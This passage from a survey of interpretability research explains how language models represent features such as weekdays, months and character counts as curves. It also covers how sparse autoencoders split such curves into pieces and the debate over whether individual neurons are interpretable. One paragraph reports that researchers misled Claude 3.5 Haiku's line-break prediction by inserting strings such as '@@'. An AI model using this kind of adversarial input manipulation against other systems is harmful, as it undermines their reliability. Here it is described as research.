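The group then edited the circle in Mistral and Llama. At the token for the starting day, they fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to points on a circle, one for each day. They moved the model's point to a different day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.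 When they tried points off the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

Editing the circle in the plane from the SAE clusters also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it gave the new answer an average log-odds lead of 2.0 over the old one, compared with 2.6 for the fitted circle. When the group applied the layer 8 circles two layers earlier, the SAE circle still gave a lead of 2.3, while the fitted circle had almost no effect. These results make it less likely that the circle is an artefact of fitting.

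The group averaged out the rest of the activation, so the experiment shows that the circle alone can supply the model with the starting day. The model may normally use other parts of the activation as well, and it may do the addition without rotating anything.

### Is a circle non-linear?

An early version of the paper started a discussion about whether such features are "non-linear". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that the 2022 toy-model paper's wording of the linear representation hypothesis conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they combine by addition and become more intense by scaling.

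A circle of weekdays contradicts only the claim that features are one-dimensional. The circle lies in a plane, so the network can still add a point on it to the vectors of other features. The cone in GPT-2 also allows scaling, because each day is a ray from the origin, and moving along the ray changes the intensity but not the day. Engels and colleagues agree. Olah considered addition and scaling much more important than dimension. Most interpretability methods could adapt to multi-dimensional features, but without addition and scaling, researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret a network's weights.

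Olah also asked what makes the weekdays one feature rather than seven related ones, and suggested continuity as a sign of a single feature. For example, if the feature is continuous, "midnight on Tuesday" should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something similar in Mistral, where "very late on" a given day lay towards the next day on the circle and "very early on" lay towards the previous one.

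Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state, are a better candidate for true non-linearity. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine random tokens. The final state has to record which token came at each position. In networks with 1,024 dimensions, each position had its own subspace, and swapping the contents of these subspaces between sequences changed the output as expected. In networks with 48 or 64 dimensions, these swaps never worked. The small networks used the same directions for every position and scaled each token's vector by a factor that depended on the position, much as the digit 7 stands for different amounts in 0.7 and 0.07. Replacing a token's vector at the right scale changed the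 output correctly in 83% to 87% of cases.

The vectors in these "onion" representations are still added together, but their lengths encode position rather than feature strength, and no position has its own subspace. This refutes the claim that neural networks learn only linear representations. It is weak evidence about large language models, since the recurrent networks with enough capacity used separate subspaces.

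### Distances along a curve

Two-dimensional plots can make a feature look simpler than it is. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions and found that the circles, which look flat in two dimensions, bend up and down in the third. Such bends may help the linear step at the start of the next layer. For example, if the coordinates of a curve include z, z² and z³, that step can compute any cubic function of z, up to a constant, as a weighted sum.

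Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates around the year. They assume that each value has its own direction and that nearby values have nearby directions, so a timeline becomes an unbroken curve and a cycle becomes a loop. If the cosine similarity of nearby values also depends only on the distance d between them, distance along the curve is proportional to distance between the values. When the cosine similarity is g(d²), with g(0) = 1, the two unit vectors are √(2 − 2g(d²)) apart, which is approximately √(−2g′(0)) · d for small d. The factor √(−2g′(0)) is the same for every small step along the curve, so it also applies to their sum.

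GPT-2's twentieth-century years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with recent years further apart. The distances between years fitted the scale log(2019 − year) with a correlation of 0.99, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. The researchers tried this scale after the ordinary one failed. Their method needs a plausible guess about the distances, which would be hard to make for a feature such as emotion.

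### Do word counts already explain the curves?

A network can have such a curve without using it. Prieto and colleagues found a ring of months in a network that only copied its input. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such shapes mathematically from a symmetry in text. How strongly two months co-occur depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March should co-occur about as much as June and August.

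In a table of these co-occurrences for the twelve months, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. The main eigenvectors shape the word embeddings, as in Nava and Wyart's account of hierarchies. The first two coordinates for month m are therefore proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which trace a circle. Later pairs of coordinates go through two, three or more cycles a year. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the interval, the amplitude of the nth pair is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where a larger σ means a slower fall. So the slowest wave is the largest, and the faster ones add ripples like the bends that Modell and colleagues saw. Calendar years do not repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. These predictions matched word embeddings and the activations of large language models.

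When the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from the table, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the right order around a circle, except for the ambiguous word "May". The researchers could reconstruct the order from the months' co-occurrences with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach", but not from those with number words, which have no season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain the spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

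So a circle in a plot is poor evidence that the model calculates with it, but a shape's origin doesn't determine whether the model uses it. Karkada and colleagues think that models exploit this geometry, and they treat its origin and its use as separate research questions. Their theory also leaves out context, which matters in a language model. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, report that co-occurrence alone does not explain the arrangement of concepts shared by different language models. But they compared clouds of activations for words in context, so their result is weak evidence about circles.

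### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed evidence that a model uses a curve concerns the number of characters in a line of text, rather than the meaning of a word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how long the lines are, and whether the next word fits. In the main example, the line already has 42 of its 50 characters, and "aluminum." needs ten more, including the space before it, so it does not fit.

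The researchers averaged the activations in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a winding curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a successful linear probe does not show that a feature is one-dimensional. The curve is a compromise between placing the counts along one line, which would require very long vectors to keep them distinguishable, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would take 150 dimensions. Fitting the curve into a few dimensions also produces ripples, as in the month embeddings. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for counts further apart point partly in opposite directions, and those for counts even further apart are similar again.

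Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, compare the count with the line width. A head attends most to the earlier token whose key has the largest dot product with the current token's query. The newline token that ends the previous line encodes the line width on its own curve. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. But the query and key matrices of certain heads rotate the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend to the newline when the end of the line is near, whatever the width. If the count and width were each encoded in one dimension, the dot product would only multiply them, so it would not peak at the right distance.

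A single attention head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. Several heads use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes these cases. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly changed predictions only where the next token was a newline. In three early layers, the researchers also subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Making this swap only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

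Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers mislead the model by changing only its input text. Some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting it into the aluminum example drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect, but strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

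### Steering along a curve

If a model uses a curve, ordinary steering should work badly, because adding more of a fixed vector moves the activation in a straight line. On a circle of weekdays, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only cos 77° ≈ 22% of the radius from the centre, so no day has a strong signal there.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses such curves in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, probability shifted from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, but along a straight line it jumped between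 days that are not neighbours, and at times unrelated words became more likely than any single answer. They also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without steering, which for weekdays was 0.93 on straight paths and 0.34 on curved ones. Across the four tasks, this deviation was on average 2.8 times as large on straight paths. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports the same contrast in a task where the steered output should follow a chosen probability distribution.

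Part of this result follows from the design, since the curve passes through the average activations for the days in between. A reverse test is less open to that objection. The group chose a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that produce it. The fitted curve matched these activations better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

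In another experiment, they assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk across it, so only the prompt determined which words were neighbours. The activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Steering along one axis of the sheet changed the position in that direction and barely changed it in the other. Word counts from the training data cannot have produced this layout, but the statistics of the prompt could have, because neighbours on the grid follow each other in the walk.

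In all these language tasks, the researchers knew the order or layout of the values in advance, and the model named a value directly in its answer. Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet tried the method on behaviours such as refusal or flattery, for which nobody knows what shape to fit.

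## Can sparse autoencoders find these features, and is there a better way?

To find curves that nobody has thought to look for, researchers need a method that starts from the activations alone. The standard one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each SAE latent has a single direction, but representing a curve takes several, so an SAE may reconstruct the activations accurately and still leave the curve unrecognisable in its latents.

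### Covering a circle

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. Four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, are enough to reconstruct every point. But SAEs with more latents reached a slightly lower loss by dividing the circle into arcs. With 24 latents, each one fired only on a short arc. The loss could keep falling until the SAE had dozens of latents.

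The gain comes from the sparsity penalty, which adds up the values of the active latents. A point halfway between two perpendicular latents needs a value of 0.71 from each, 1.41 in total, while a latent pointing at it needs a value of 1. An ideal encoder that rebuilds each point from the two nearest latents would have an average penalty of 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. The extra latents reduce the penalty very little and add nothing to what four latents already show about the circle.

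This would be harmless if an SAE had latents to spare. Michaud and colleagues worry that it might instead use them on common curves and miss rarer features. To study this, they assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ_i n_i = N

where p_i is how often feature i occurs, n_i is the number of latents it gets, L_i is the loss that remains on it, and N is the size of the dictionary. If every feature is simply present or absent, one latent represents it fully and a second adds nothing. The SAE therefore finds the N most common features.

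A sparse autoencoder can keep assigning more latents to manifolds, the curves and surfaces along which some features vary. Suppose the loss on feature i falls as n_i^−β, where n_i is the number of latents assigned to it, and its frequency p_i falls as i^−(1+α), where i is its rank from most to least common. In the best allocation, adding a latent to any feature reduces the total loss by the same amount, so β p_i n_i^−(1+β) is equal for all features. This gives n_i ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

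If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, γ is above 1 and the sum of i^−γ converges, so the most common manifolds keep fixed shares of the latents however large the SAE becomes. The rarest feature found gets about one latent, so N · i^−γ is roughly constant at that feature, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8. An SAE with 100 times as many latents then finds about 40 times as many features, and more than a fifth of the latents go to the most common manifold.

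A single manifold can cause the problem. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with β far below α, and all the others were either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

### Does this happen in real models?

The answer depends on the shape of the manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with β at about 0.05. When they let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

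One likely reason is that a ReLU latent fires wherever a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold, which in a plane is everywhere on one side of a straight line. On a single circle, such a line can cut off an arc as short as you like. But on a thick ring, a line that cuts off a 52° arc at radius 0.5 cuts off a 154° arc at radius 2, so narrow latents are no longer possible. The thick ring may be the more realistic case, since the weekday circle in GPT-2 also varies in radius.

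The value of α is even less certain. Michaud and colleagues measured how often each latent fires in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google released for its Gemma models. The frequencies fell with rank i as i^−0.57 in one SAE and i^−0.74 in the other. The researchers take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but their formula, i^−(1+α), gives −0.43 and −0.26. A negative α would put these SAEs in the harmless regime. However, if several latents share one manifold, the latents' frequencies are a poor guide to the features' frequencies.

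If the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) divide a low-dimensional manifold finely, they should have close neighbours that point in almost the same direction. Few latents had such neighbours in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. A meaningful fraction did in an SAE for the image model InceptionV1, but these may have been duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs divide manifolds this way in real models.

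### Curves in pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked at how SAEs divide up known manifolds. In what they call compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and provides coordinates for every point. In tiling, different latents cover different regions. At the extreme, tiling shatters the manifold into regions that share almost no latents. In an intermediate regime, which they call dilution, regions share many active latents, but no small group of latents can reconstruct the whole manifold.

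They first built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. They then trained TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents for each activation and set the rest to zero. Compact capture worked best when k was about 4. The SAE shattered the shapes when k was smaller and diluted them when it was larger. So whether a shape is easy to recognise can depend on k, and nobody knows the right k for a real model in advance.

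The researchers then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 latents active at a time, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each known manifold, they added latents one by one, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The total variance explained levelled off only after many more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, so the SAEs had preserved the shapes but spread each one across many latents.

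For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, gives a simpler example. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve, and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither suggests a continuous scale.

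Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several known problems with SAEs. Two training runs may learn different latents because there are many equally good ways to divide up a curve. Steering with one latent may fail because it pushes the activation off the curve. Both explanations are plausible, but other causes could produce the same problems.

If the pieces of a curve are scattered over many latents, researchers need a way to match them up. Engels and colleagues clustered latents by direction, which found the weekdays in GPT-2. But latents that span a subspace may be perpendicular, and latents at opposite ends of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by when they fire. They set s_i to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

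P(s) ∝ exp(Σ_i h_i s_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j)

The number h_i accounts for how often latent i fires overall. J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together after accounting for the other latents, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents that jointly span a curve fire together, while latents that tile it exclude each other, so a strong J_ij of either sign suggests that the two latents represent the same curve.

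In a test with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature, these couplings separated the groups well, but cosine similarity did not. The test covered only nine latents, though, and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires when another does, also worked well. When the researchers ran their method on a whole SAE, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a curve they had not known about, representing the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still consider the method unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing. They call for tools that treat whole shapes as their basic units, which Goodfire says it is developing.

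### The geometry built into each design

Part of the problem is that every SAE design has an assumption about the shape of features built into its encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these assumptions from the region in which each latent can fire. In a standard ReLU SAE, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of a JumpReLU SAE, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero, so both designs can isolate a feature with one latent only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. A TopK SAE can separate features by angle, but it uses the same number of latents for a one-dimensional feature as for a twenty-dimensional one.

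To avoid both limits, the group designed an SAE called SpaDE. Each of its latents has a prototype w_i, a point in activation space, and responds according to the distance from that point:

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², −λ‖x − w₂‖², …)

Sparsemax replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which usually sets many of them to zero. A latent can then respond to a small region around its prototype, and features with more dimensions can use more latents.

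The group first tested the designs on artificial clusters of points in a plane. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of the cluster it covers. For a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored at most 0.5, while the best SpaDE latent scored 1. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs adjusted how many latents they used. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE also had the best-scoring latents for each of ten image classes.

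However, these experiments used concepts that exclude one another, such as classes of images. A language model's activation may combine many features at once, and then the distance from a prototype depends on all of them. SpaDE shows that the choice of encoder affects which features an SAE can find, but it still covers a shape with many local latents that need to be grouped.

### Back to neurons

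Another response is to return to studying the original network's neurons instead of training a second network. In a transformer, these neurons are in the MLP layers. Each one computes a number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result back to the stream. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE latents as parts of circuits, the sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". To check a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured whether the preference survived. They then replaced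 the circuit itself with average values and measured whether the preference disappeared.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAEs because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each unit's influence closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons were enough for a near-perfect score on both checks. In another task, the model had to name the capital of a given city's state. The group found small sets of neurons for steps such as identifying the state, and could change the answer by steering them. But a sparse circuit does not show that its neurons each have one meaning, because they may do something unrelated on other inputs.

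In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and rejected superposition as the explanation for the classic examples. Cammarata had helped find the best known of these, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons. The researchers had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from them. Cammarata now argues that no neuron does, and knows of no other published circuit like it. According to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a famous neuron for both cat faces and car fronts can also be explained more simply, as responding to a V shape that both share.

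When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks that apparently unrelated jobs usually grow out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

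The 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on which jobs count as related. Other researchers were sceptical of the broader conclusion. According to the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals.

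Cammarata's colleagues tested neurons more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron's behaviour. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are truly polysemantic.

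The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) found a less encouraging pattern across 23 open models in its reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other model families without experts. A larger model may therefore be harder to understand even if its neurons are more selective, because explaining one prediction requires covering more of them. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router's sorting of tokens. The group has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

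### How much does this count against superposition?

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and questions about the fourth Gospel. These topics look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

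Finding that two unrelated features rarely activate a neuron together is not necessarily evidence against superposition, which works because features that share space are rarely active at the same time. Suppose a neuron responds to two unrelated features, each independently active on 1% of tokens. Both are active on 0.01% of tokens and at least one is active on 1.99%, so they coincide in only 0.5% of the cases in which the neuron fires.

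Examining a neuron's output can provide a stricter test, because the neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. If two features that required unrelated outputs shared a neuron, its vector would have to contain part of both outputs, and the neuron would add the unwanted part even when only one feature was active. A lack of such vectors would be evidence against this kind of sharing. It would be weaker evidence against features being spread thinly over many neurons, since each output vector might then contain only a small part of any one feature.

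The neuron results also leave the geometry of the residual stream open. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, all of which write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. This does not prove that the stream stores more features than it has dimensions, because many neurons may write the same thing, but it shows why clean neurons would not rule that out. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects clean neurons alongside superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

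In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons avoids having to train an SAE and the reconstruction errors it introduces, but it may not solve the problem of curves. Neurons, like SAE features, take weighted sums of the residual stream's coordinates, so each neuron may respond to only part of a curve such as the one for character count. Researchers would then still have to work out which neurons respond to the same curve.
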